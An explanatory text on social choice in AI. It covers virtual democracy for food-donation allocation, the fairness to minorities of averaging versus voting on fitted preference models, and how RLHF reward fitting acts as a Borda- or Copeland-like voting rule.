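A system with fewer voters and more time can skip the averaging and have every model vote on every decision. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses the term virtual democracy for the general approach of having fitted models of people vote in their place on each new decision. The work was prompted by a food charity with a few dozen voters and hundreds of possible recipients for each donation, where the choice of voting rule matters again.

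Because the models will get some preferences wrong, one proposal is to choose a voting rule that usually gives the same result on the predicted rankings as it would on people's true ones.

To study this, they use the Mallows model, in which each pair that a predicted ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by a number φ between 0 and 1. If a voter's true ranking is A-B-C and φ is 0.5, the prediction is exactly right 38 percent of the time. A-C-B and B-A-C, which each have one pair wrong, are each predicted 19 percent of the time, and the complete reversal, C-B-A, 5 percent of the time.

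Under this model, Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda rule is robust to prediction errors. If two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the probability that these errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. A large enough gap, for example, keeps this probability to at most ½<sup>n</sup> with n voters, which is about one in a million for 20 voters. The required gap depends on how accurate the models of voters are, but not on the number of voters or options.

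The proof doesn't establish how large the gap in Borda scores must be in practice, so the researchers also simulated 100 voters and 40 options. When φ was 0.3 or less, errors never reversed the order of a pair of options. With more noise they sometimes did, but the risk fell quickly as the gap grew.

They also prove that a large family of rules lacks this robustness. The family contains every rule that follows the head-to-head majorities whenever these put the options in a consistent order, and the Copeland rule belongs to it. The proof relies on an electorate like the following one, with 100 voters and ten options:

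- 60 voters rank X first, Y second and the other eight options below.
- 40 voters rank Y first, then the other eight, and X last.

X beats every other option by 60 votes to 40, so Copeland elects X. But if the models reverse X and Y for 15 of the 60 voters who prefer X, Y beats X by 55 to 45 and Copeland elects Y. This mistake is easy to make for those 60 voters because they rank X and Y next to each other. The models almost never make it for the other 40, who place X and Y nine positions apart. Adding more voters doesn't help, because the errors all favour Y.

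The Borda rule elects Y both times, by 840 points to 540 on the true rankings. This avoids the error, but 60 percent of the voters put X first. Robustness means only that a rule picks the same winner despite errors in the rankings. Someone who thinks the majority's favourite should win has no reason to prefer a rule that reliably elects something else. Kahng and colleagues caution that their two results are not directly comparable, since Borda and the majority rules measure the margin between options differently.

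The result also assumes that the models' errors for different voters are independent, but models of the same form may make the same errors. If many voters prefer medium-sized charities and every model can only score charities higher for being larger or for being smaller, all the models will misplace the medium-sized ones, and no voting rule can correct that.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

The charity was 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe spending a year building a system in which models of the people involved vote on who receives each donation.

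Until then, employees called dispatchers had chosen the recipients by hand, each handling over 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose organisations that were convenient or that they remembered from recent deliveries, and 20 percent of the recipients received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted a fairer distribution. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poorer neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

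The voters were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. All but one were white. The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually know nothing about how the food arrives and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them.

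Participants compared pairs of potential recipients described by features that stakeholders had named in an earlier study: travel time, number of clients, the neighbourhood's poverty, income and access to healthy food, and how recently and how often the organisation had received donations. Some people also took the type of food into account. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions in a first session, and the researchers fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to the answers.

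Most participants then wrote their own scoring rule, giving points to each feature. Writing a rule made some of them notice inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen people answered another 50 to 100 questions afterwards so that their fitted models would reflect what they now thought.

Fifteen participants saw both models side by side, without being told which was which, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own written rule. For the 14 people with results for both, the fitted models predicted an average of 83 percent of answers on 50 new comparisons, and the written rules predicted 78 percent. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the fitted models at about 90 percent. Half of the 14 fitted models reached that level,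 but one got only 56 percent right, while the same person's written rule got 80 percent.

Some participants put other concerns ahead of accuracy. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, which predicted 76 percent of his answers, over a fitted model that predicted 90 percent. He thought that a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices. An employee made the opposite choice. Her written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, while her comparisons favoured short journeys, and she decided that the comparisons better reflected what mattered in practice. A designer who chose models only by their predictive accuracy would have given the director a vote that he did not endorse.

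### Unequal votes and a human dispatcher

All but one participant thought some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave employees 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Even donors thought donors should have little influence, because their part ends when the food leaves the building.

Lee and colleagues divided each group's votes equally among its members. Each employee's model therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with 3 for someone from a recipient organisation and fewer than 2 for a donor. The voters chose this arrangement themselves, which counts in its favour, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the three employees. It also weakens the statistical argument for Borda, since errors cancel less well when three models hold nearly half the votes.

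For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with each one's Borda score, its average rank in each group and the features on which it stands out. The dispatcher then makes the final choice.

Almost all the participants wanted a person to keep that role. One employee said that a computer would never know which organisation loves peaches and bakes them into pies. *People Over Algorithms*, by the charity's software platform, Food Rescue Hero, takes a similar view and gives the example of a dispatcher who knows that a homeless shelter is unusually full because of the rain. The features on which the models vote would not include such facts.

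Voters with an interest in the outcome might also try to shape their models to benefit themselves. Lee and colleagues consider this virtually impossible because each model takes part in many unpredictable decisions, but that seems too confident. A large food pantry's size stays the same from one decision to the next, so its representative could benefit by always favouring large pantries. With 3 percent of the votes, though, one representative wouldn't gain much.

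### How the allocations changed

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 donations the charity had handled over five months in 2018, and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, 0 = all equal, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | 5% | 20% |
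| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, with slightly shorter journeys. The feared conflict between fairness and efficiency did not appear in these data, perhaps because the dispatchers' habits had been neither very fair nor very efficient.

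It is less clear how much of the improvement came from voting. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so any method that doesn't depend on a dispatcher's memory would have reduced the inequality. Random choice doesn't account for need or distance, so it can't explain the other gains. But a simple formula written by the staff might have achieved them too, and Lee and colleagues did not test one. The simulation checked opening hours and whether an organisation accepted that type of food, but real dispatchers would sometimes have overruled the models for reasons missing from the records.

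### What the participants thought

Every participant said the system and the charity seemed fairer because the charity cared about fairness and included several groups. Several called the Borda count democratic, although the researchers had avoided that word when explaining it. Three found it hard to think of any alternative, which suggests that they approved of it without weighing it against other voting rules.

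Seeing the models also showed employees that they disagreed among themselves about how much weight to give poverty and an organisation's size. The volunteers' models varied widely, though employees had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. A charity could learn from models in this way without letting them vote on any decision.

One volunteer came to trust the charity less because she learned that its employees gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the system fair because everyone had contributed, but she wondered whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had. Her doubt was reasonable, since eight of the 23 models in the final vote belonged to people who had left the study before the session in which participants checked what their models had learned.

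The people who gave these opinions had volunteered for the project and spent hours on it, and the research team that built the system interviewed them. There was no comparison group, so the interviews don't show what people at a food pantry that took no part in the project would think of the system.

### What became of the system

Lee and colleagues built the tool into the charity's software, and Kahng and colleagues describe it as an implemented system that uses the Borda rule. But in 2019 the next step was still to try it in daily operation, and it is unclear whether dispatchers ever relied on the votes in their normal work.

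The platform later introduced a feature that recommends recipients to dispatchers. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, 412 Food Rescue finds it valuable, and a user reports that it helps staff send donations to newer or underserved organisations. The feature has the same aim as the 2019 project, but that doesn't show that it uses votes from models of stakeholders. The charity's use of another AI tool is better documented. *RescueLens* (2025) reports that 412 Food Rescue has used a language model since May 2025 to analyse volunteers' written feedback, which involves no voting.

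## Whether minorities get a fair share of decisions

A system can combine models of people's moral judgements by averaging their weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for driverless cars, or by letting each model vote, as Lee and colleagues did for food donations. These methods can produce different decisions even in a single choice between two patients, and they differ in how often a minority gets the decision it prefers.

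### Averaging scores or counting votes

Suppose a designer has fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each of three people's judgements. In two of the models, patient A scores 0.6 higher than patient B, and in the third, A scores 1.5 lower.

| Person | A's score minus B's | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.6 | 73% |
| Second | +0.6 | 73% |
| Third | −1.5 | 7% |
| **Average** | **−0.1** | **50.6%** |

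The averaged model gives the kidney to B, who is ahead by 0.1. But two of the three people favour A, and if all three judged the pair many times, they would choose A 50.6 percent of the time.

The results differ because scores, unlike votes, have no upper limit. If the third person's gap doubled to 3, their effect on the average would double, but their chance of choosing B would rise only from 93 to 99.9 percent.

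### Whether strength of preference should count

Averaging may give the better answer if two people find the choice close and the third thinks that choosing A would be a serious wrong. Giving the kidney to B then looks like a reasonable compromise. But all three are judging what should happen to strangers. The third person loses nothing if A gets the kidney, and it isn't obvious why one strong opinion should outweigh two mild ones. Strength of opinion seems more relevant to food donations, where some voters represent organisations that need the food, but those voters also have the most to gain by exaggerating.

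The answer may also depend on how the system uses the scores. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, cite an argument that averaging is a principled choice when the size of the scores affects the final decision. They propose a different method for systems that only need to rank the options.

The fitted scores are a poor measure of strength of preference, because they reflect how reliably people choose. They are also imprecise. If the third person chose B 86 percent of the time instead of 93 percent, the gap would be 1.1 and the averaged model would pick A. A Moral Machine user made about 14 comparisons in total. Even if the third person had judged this one pair 14 times, the averaged model's choice would depend on whether they chose B 12 or 13 times.

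A designer who wants the strength of people's preferences to count should therefore ask about it directly. Otherwise, the designer can rescale everyone's weights to the same overall size, so that nobody gains influence just by answering more consistently.

### A 30 percent minority

In the three-person example, averaging let one person prevail over two. But Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging favours the larger group when everyone's weights have the same overall size. They assume a population split into a majority and a minority, with identical weights within each group. They then draw pairs of alternatives at random, with differences in every direction equally likely, and calculate how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

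With two features, a group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle between two arrows shows how much the groups disagree. Suppose 70 percent of people care only about a patient's youth and 30 percent care only about how little the patient drank. Their arrows are at right angles, and the groups disagree on half of all pairs of patients, those in which one patient is younger and the other drank less.

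Averaging gives youth a weight of 0.7 and light drinking a weight of 0.3. If both features are on comparable scales, the minority wins a dispute only when the gap in drinking is more than 2.3 times the gap in age (0.7 / 0.3). The minority's share of disputes is the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's arrow (23.2 degrees) divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows (90 degrees), which is 26 percent.

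Now suppose the arrows are 120 degrees apart, because the minority also has a mild preference for older patients. Its weights are −0.5 for youth and 0.87 for light drinking. The average weight for youth is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55, and for light drinking it is 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.26. The average arrow is 25.3 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 25.3 / 120, or 21 percent, of disputes.

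| Angle between the groups | Comparisons in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than 30 percent of disputes, and its share shrinks as the disagreement grows. This is a defect, but a majority vote on each case would be worse for this minority, which would lose every dispute regardless of how much the groups disagreed. Feffer and colleagues compare averaging with a proportional share, and majority voting falls further short of that standard.

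Whether a minority should get a proportional share of decisions depends on what it believes. A proportional share seems fair when people weigh age and drinking differently and nobody can show who is right. But if 10 percent of voters wanted cars to spare white pedestrians over Black ones, a proportional rule would give them their share of decisions too. A designer would have to exclude some preferences before using the rule, and the rule can't identify which ones.

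### When groups misreport their preferences

These figures are for groups that report their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues also let each group report false weights, and prove that the majority can always report weights that make the average match its true preferences.

Suppose the 70 percent who care only about youth report a weight of 0.90 for youth and −0.43 for light drinking, as if they preferred heavy drinkers. The 30 percent who care only about drinking give light drinking a weight of 1, so its average weight is 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is zero. The system then decides by age alone, and the minority wins no disputes. The minority can't improve its position by changing its report, since it has already put all its weight on drinking.

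In a Nash equilibrium, neither group can do better by changing its report alone. If the groups do not randomise their reports, the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. However, no such equilibrium exists when the groups' views are close to opposite, and the range of angles without one is wider when the groups are similar in size. With a 30 percent minority, there is no equilibrium once the angle between their views reaches about 155 degrees, and with a 45 percent minority, the limit is about 125 degrees.

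The minority gains much less from misreporting. If the majority is honest and the arrows are at right angles, the minority's best false report raises its share of disputes only from 26 to 28 percent.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that a group's members don't need to coordinate if they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Visitors to the Moral Machine website had little reason to work this out. Organisations negotiating over a hospital's rules would have the motive and the information, so the result seems more relevant to them.

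### Lotteries and medians

Random dictatorship solves both problems in this model. The system picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 30 percent minority then has a 30 percent chance of winning any dispute. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if that person is picked, and the system then follows it.

The drawback depends on how often the system draws. If it draws one person to govern all its decisions, the minority has a 30 percent chance of winning every dispute and a 70 percent chance of winning none. If it draws again for each case, the minority wins about 30 percent of disputes over time, but two identical disputes will have different outcomes 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A hospital would have to tell some patients that an identical patient got a kidney last week because the draw picked a different voter. Feffer and colleagues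 also report economists' objections that such lotteries may be unsuitable for momentous decisions because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone except the person drawn.

Random dictatorship also requires knowing people's first choices. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that pooled pairwise comparisons do not always reveal first choices. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on people's comparisons of answers.) Suppose half of a population ranks three options A-B-C and the other half ranks them C-B-A. People then split 50 to 50 on every pair of options. They would also split 50 to 50 on every pair if half ranked the options B-A-C and half C-A-B. Yet under random dictatorship, B should win half of the draws in the second population and none in the first. Fitting a separate model to each person's answers, instead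 of one model to everybody's, avoids this problem.

Their method calculates which population shares are consistent with the comparisons, then sets each option's probability accordingly. It guarantees each option's supporters at least some fraction of their proportional share and limits what a group can gain by misreporting. They prove that neither the Borda rule nor maximal lotteries, a voting rule that sometimes uses chance, offers either guarantee.

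In Feffer and colleagues' model, using the median weight for each feature instead of the average also removes the incentive to misreport. But the majority is more than half of the group, so the median is always the majority's weight, and the minority wins no disputes even when everyone is honest.

### Taking turns

A system that makes many decisions could instead keep track of who has got their way so far. Chandak, Goel and Peters study voting rules of this kind in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2024). Their basic requirement is that if 30 percent of voters agree with one another in every round, at least 30 percent of the decisions should have support from within that group.

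Sequential Phragmén is one rule that meets this requirement. It is adapted from a method that Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing the Swedish parliament. Each decision carries a load of 1, which the rule divides among the voters who support it. The rule picks the option that keeps its supporters' accumulated loads lowest.

Suppose seven voters always favour the younger patient and three always favour the lighter drinker, and these are never the same patient:

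1. In the first case, a win would cost each majority voter 1/7 and each minority voter 1/3, so the majority wins.
2. In the second, another win would bring each majority voter's total to 2/7, or 0.29. That is still less than 1/3, so the majority wins again.
3. In the third, a majority win would bring the total to 3/7, or 0.43, so the minority wins.

After ten cases, the majority has won seven and the minority three. But if the third case was identical to the first, the younger patient lost only because of how earlier cases were decided. That patient could reasonably complain that decisions about other patients' kidneys should not affect their own case.

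The guarantee also counts decisions that everyone supports. If disputed and undisputed cases alternate, each undisputed decision makes all the voters' costs equal again, and the majority wins every dispute. The minority still supports half of all decisions, more than its 30 percent, so the guarantee is met. A minority can therefore get its proportional share of decisions without winning any of the disputed ones.

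Proportional Approval Voting gives stronger guarantees. It counts a voter's first approved decision as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and picks the series of decisions with the highest total. But it needs everyone's preferences about all the cases in advance, and a hospital doesn't know which patients will need kidneys next year.

Every proportional rule in this setting is open to strategic voting. Under Sequential Phragmén, for instance, a voter whose favourite option will win anyway can pretend not to support it, avoid the load the rule places on the winner's supporters, and have more influence on the next case. The order of the cases can also change the results, which gives power to whoever sets the order.

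### The Moral Machine test

Chandak and colleagues tried these rules on Moral Machine data. Individual users had answered too few questions to be modelled accurately, so they fitted one model to each of 197 countries and treated the countries as voters. They created 100 rounds of decisions, each with 100 alternatives, and each country's model supported its favourite alternative. For comparison, they also trained one combined model on 100 answers from each country.

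The combined model picked the option with the most support in 84 percent of rounds. The proportional rules did so less often, spread satisfaction more evenly, and gave a better result to the country at the 25th percentile. So training on equal numbers of answers from every country did not produce a proportional compromise.

Chandak and colleagues deliberately chose alternatives that divided the countries, because randomly chosen ones usually produced very similar preferences. The results are therefore evidence about how the rules behave when countries disagree. Treating countries as voters also hides minorities within them. Chandak and colleagues say the results don't show that such models are ready for use.

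Giving minorities a share of decisions usually lowers average satisfaction, since picking the most popular option each time maximises it. But on ballots from elections in California and Colorado, Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than the usual method while barely lowering the average.

Pooling preferences can also under-represent minorities when language models are trained. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, compared a single model of people's preferences with a method that keeps different patterns of preference separate. In a controlled test, the second method raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. That gap is still large, and the test doesn't show how the method would work with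 real, overlapping groups.

### One fixed rule with proportional shares

Rules based on taking turns can decide identical cases differently, so Baharav and colleagues looked for a single set of weights that would share decisions fairly. Their solution represents each person's weights as an arrow and uses the angular mean, which is the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to all the others.

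With two groups and a 30 percent minority, this arrow lies 30 percent of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's. If the groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, it is 27 degrees from the majority's, and the minority wins 27 / 90, or 30 percent, of disputes. If they are 120 degrees apart, it is 36 degrees from the majority's, and the minority again wins 30 percent.

Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, each group's agreement with the resulting rankings is at least proportional to its size. This guarantee also includes comparisons that nobody disputes. The proof assumes that differences between alternatives are equally likely in every direction, but the method remained proportional in experiments that dropped this assumption.

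The angular mean can also base decisions on something nobody cares about. Suppose 70 percent of people want kidneys to go to younger patients, 30 percent want them to go to older ones, and nobody cares about drinking. The angular mean lies 54 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the only way to turn the arrow is to give drinking some weight. Youth gets a weight of 0.59 and drinking gets 0.81, and an arbitrary tie-break decides whether the system favours light or heavy drinkers. Drinking then works as a kind of lottery between the two groups, and the hospital would be giving patients a reason that no voter accepts.

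Such extreme division seems rare in the existing data. Baharav and colleagues fitted weights for 137 Moral Machine users, 404 people from Keswani and colleagues' kidney study and 19 voters from the food-donation project. The average angle between two people's weights was 21 degrees for the Moral Machine, 57 for kidneys and 62 for food. On these data, averaging, the angular mean and the Borda rule gave almost equally proportional results. The choice between averaging and voting may therefore matter less than the two-group model suggests, at least for groups as similar as these.

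To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features in each dataset that divided people most. In the kidney data, the worst-off voter then got 0.3 times their proportional share of agreement under averaging and 3.3 times under the angular mean. But with 404 voters, a proportional share is only 0.25 percent of comparisons, so even under the angular mean the worst-off voter agreed with less than 1 percent of the system's rankings of pairs.

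Proportional Sequential Borda reduces voters' influence as their favourites enter the ranking. It raised the figure to about 19 percent, but it does not apply the same weights to every case. Even in the original kidney data, with all eight features, the worst-off voter agreed with the outcome of only about a third of comparisons under every method, less than the half expected from random choice.

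## How training on human comparisons acts as a voting rule

Language models also learn from people's comparisons of answers, including answers to moral questions. Their developers usually fit one model to everybody's comparisons instead of a separate model for each person, so fitting the model also combines the votes.

The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call it the primary strategy of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for making language models more controllable and aligning them with human values. It has three stages:

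1. **Compare.** People see a question, called a prompt, with two possible answers, and pick the better one.
2. **Score.** Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single number, its reward. They usually use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance of choosing one answer over another depends on the difference between their rewards.
3. **Train.** Developers adjust the language model so that it gives high-reward answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

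In the idealised version of the third stage, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e<sup>k × reward</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. The developer can increase k by weakening the penalty.

Suppose 55 percent of people prefer answer A to a moral question and 45 percent prefer answer B. The fitted reward for A is then 0.20 higher than the reward for B. If the language model gave the two answers equally often before training and k is 5, it will give A 73 percent of the time after training.

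If 55 percent of people choose A over B, the reward model is the same as if one person had compared them many times and chosen A 55 percent of the time. RLHF treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared opinion. When people's preferences actually conflict, fitting the rewards acts as a voting rule, because it turns those preferences into one ranking.

### The Borda rule inside the reward model

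For a single prompt, the fitted rewards rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule, provided that people's preferences between every pair of answers are known and each answer can have any reward. An answer's Borda score here is the share of comparisons it wins against each other answer, averaged over those answers.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key equation back to work on tournaments that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. The proof has two steps:

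1. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. If an answer won 60 percent of its comparisons and the model predicted 55 percent, raising its reward slightly would make the observed choices more probable, so the fit could not be the best one.
2. Take any two answers with different rewards. The model predicts that the one with the higher reward will do better against every third answer and will win more than half of its comparisons with the other. Its predicted win rate is therefore higher, and by the first step so is its actual win rate.

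In an invented example, a prompt asks whether a patient's age should count when two people need the same kidney. Answer A says it should, and answer B says it shouldn't. Answer C makes the same case as B but contains a typo. Of the people asked, 55 percent rank the answers A-B-C and 45 percent rank them B-C-A.

With only A and B to compare, A wins by 55 to 45. With C included, the results look like this:

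| Answer | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | **0.725** | **0.53** |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

B now has the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 63 percent of people would choose B over A, although only 45 percent would. This error occurs because B has a single reward, and its perfect record against C raises the reward used to predict its result against A. If the language model gave all three answers equally often before training and k is 5, it will now give B 93 percent of the time and A 7 percent.

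The Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head majorities, still picks A, because A beats both of the others by 55 to 45. Some developers may be using this rule without having chosen it. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce people's choices on each pair to a single label for the majority's preferred answer. Fitting a reward model to those labels produces the Copeland ranking, so a step that looks like data cleaning can decide which moral view the model learns.

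The Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics say it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Its supporters might defend B as the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45 percent rank A last. But B looks like a compromise here only because C is in the comparison. People who think age should not count object to A just as much whether or not somebody has written a worse version of their own answer.

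### Near-copies

The problem matters for language models because they generate the answers that people compare. A model may produce one argument in ten slightly different wordings and another only once, and these counts depend as much on how the developers sampled the answers as on what people prefer.

Adding a copy of an option can change which option comes first, even if people like the copy exactly as much as the original. Suppose people prefer A to B by 60 to 40, A to D by 60 to 40, and B to D by 75 to 25. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average and B wins 57.5 percent, so A comes first. If a copy of D is added, A's average stays at 60 percent, but B moves into first place with 63.3 percent because its 75 percent win rate against D now counts twice.

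Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed in 2025, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. If D and its duplicate each count for half, B's average returns to 57.5 percent and A wins again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with such weights, adding a near-copy hardly changes the rewards of the other answers.

In the kidney example, the repair would still leave B ahead of A in the fitted model, even if B and C count for half each, because everyone chooses B over C. The proof assumes that people's choices between two answers get closer to an even split as the answers become more alike. This assumption can fail when two answers differ only by a typing error, because people may all prefer the corrected version while caring very little about the difference. Someone also has to decide how to measure likeness, since two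 answers can share nearly all their words but differ on whether an action is wrong.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that each answer's reward can be set independently of the others. A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the text, and changing the reward of one answer changes the rewards of others.

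Fitting a linear reward model, which uses one weight per feature, to human comparisons can reverse a preference that everybody shares. Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for Bradley-Terry fitting and many similar methods. The result holds even when a linear model could represent each person's own ranking perfectly.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler account of how this happens. In an invented example that uses the same idea, each of four answers has a score from 0 to 100 for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Two thirds of people care only about helpfulness, and the other third only about harmlessness.

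| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| X | 11 | 91 | −0.02 |
| Y | 20 | 60 | 0.37 |
| Z | 60 | 5 | 0.86 |

Everyone prefers X to W because X is more helpful and more harmless. Yet the best-fitting linear model gives X a lower reward than W, because its weights for helpfulness and harmlessness are both negative.

Those weights are odd, since nobody wants less of either quality, but they fit the other comparisons best. People prefer Y to W by two to one, although Y is only slightly more helpful and much less harmless. The model can fit this preference by rewarding harm. That alone would push Z's reward too high, so the model also penalises helpfulness, which brings Z's reward back down. The mistake about X and W worsens the fit very little, because they differ by only one point on each feature.

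X would rank above W if each of the four answers could have its own reward. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can still go against unanimous preferences, including when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its weights. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

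They also found that linear models avoid this failure if the comparisons cover every direction of difference equally and the differences are all the same size. The comparisons in the table don't meet this condition, because nearly all of them set a more helpful answer against a more harmless one. Real data will rarely meet it exactly, but developers could get closer by rescaling the differences, giving more weight to rare kinds of comparison, or collecting more of them.

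### What it costs to respect agreement

These proofs show that unanimous preferences can be reversed, but they don't show how often this happens. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how often a fitted model overrides people's shared preferences and how much the model would have to change to respect them.

The method adds a separate correction, called slack, to the reward the linear formula gives each answer. It then finds the smallest total slack for which the rewards satisfy every unanimous preference and every majority preference by at least a chosen margin. When majorities form a Condorcet cycle, the method drops some majority preferences to break the cycle but keeps all the unanimous ones. In the four-answer example, a correction of 0.03 to X's reward would be enough, since the other rewards already agree with the majority.

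The total slack never has to exceed the margin multiplied by about a quarter of the square of the number of answers, so it can be small if the margin is tiny. But each correction applies to only one answer, so it can't help with answers the model has never seen. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that also penalises the linear formula itself for each preference it fails to satisfy. They then use the formula without the corrections.

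They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. For each of 500 questions, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The table shows the percentage of these shared preferences that the linear formulas reversed.

| | Ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences reversed | 2.24% | 0.44% |
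| Other majority preferences reversed | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All preferences reversed | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The improvement on majority preferences is not clear-cut, because Bradley-Terry fitting follows Borda scores when possible, and the Borda rule sometimes overrules a majority by design. A supporter of that rule would not count all of the 22.71 percent as errors. Nobody would defend reversing unanimous preferences, but ordinary fitting did this in only about one in 45 cases.

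The figures also describe the same preferences that the researchers used to fit the formulas. Each formula had 768 weights, so it could easily match quirks of the 2,000 statements. A test on statements left out of the fitting would show whether the new method also respects people's agreement on new answers, which are the reason for having a formula.

### Why comparisons do not reveal total welfare

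Someone might care less about whether training respects people's rankings than about how well the answers serve people overall. Economists call the average value people get from an outcome its welfare, and comparisons can't reliably show which answer has higher welfare.

In two hypothetical towns, people rate answers from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). They choose between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number η that sets how consistent their choices are. With η = 5, someone chooses a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3 percent of the time, and an answer worth 0.2 over a worthless one 73 percent of the time.

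- **In the first town,** everyone values A 0.04 more than B.
- **In the second town,** three quarters of people value A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 1.

In both towns, people choose A over B in 55 percent of comparisons. But A's average value is 0.04 higher than B's in the first town and 0.10 lower in the second. If each person makes only one comparison, the data from the two towns look the same, however many people take part.

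In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much welfare a training method can lose because of this. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value that the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while a distortion of 2 means that the method achieves only half the best possible average value in the worst case.

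In the second town, a method that follows the 55 percent picks A, which is worth 0.15 on average, instead of B, which is worth 0.25. The ratio of B's average value to A's is 1.67. Distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population.

### Choosing a lottery instead of an answer

The method with the least distortion in Gölz and colleagues' analysis gives each answer a probability of being chosen, instead of ranking the answers. These probabilities form a maximal lottery, which no single answer or other lottery would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

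If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks that answer. In the kidney example it picks A, with or without C. Chance comes in only when majorities form a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of such a cycle in their 2024 paper, with 23 voters:

- A beats B by 12 to 11.
- B beats C by 13 to 10.
- C beats A by 15 to 8.

The Borda rule picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority and picks B. The maximal lottery picks B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11. Against this lottery, each option wins as many votes as it loses on average. For example, C beats A by 7 votes and loses to B by 3, so its average gain against A (7 × 3/11) equals its average loss against B (3 × 7/11).

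Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It uses a model of how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, rather than a reward for each answer. Two versions of the language model compete to produce the answer people would prefer, and training aims for a Nash equilibrium of this game. With a fixed set of answers and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

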